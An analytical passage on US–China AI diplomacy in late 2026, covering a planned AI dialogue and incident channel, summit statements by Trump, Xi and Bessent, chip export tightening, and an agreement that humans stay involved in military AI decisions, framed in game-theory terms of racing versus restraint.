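Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI, along with the channel for handling AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

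These plans cover only the exchange of information, so neither government would have to train a smaller model, delay a release or admit inspectors. The exchanges could still make restraint more likely later. If both governments ran the same tests and found the same dangerous behaviour, they might come to see their situation as a stag hunt, in which each prefers restraint if the other also shows it, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. An incident channel could also stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But it carries only what a government chooses to report, so neither side could use it to confirm that the other has stopped racing.

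Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI. He later said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times), but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

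Neither leader is reported to have offered to slow development. Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins". That is close to the winner-takes-all assumption under which the models predict the most racing. On 16 November, two days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

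The meeting did produce one apparent restraint. On 20 November Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also cites Bessent for this account. The understanding is broader than one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns how the two countries use AI, so each can still build any system it likes, as long as a person is involved before the system launches a major operation. Bessent said the understanding would not affect their competition for supremacy.
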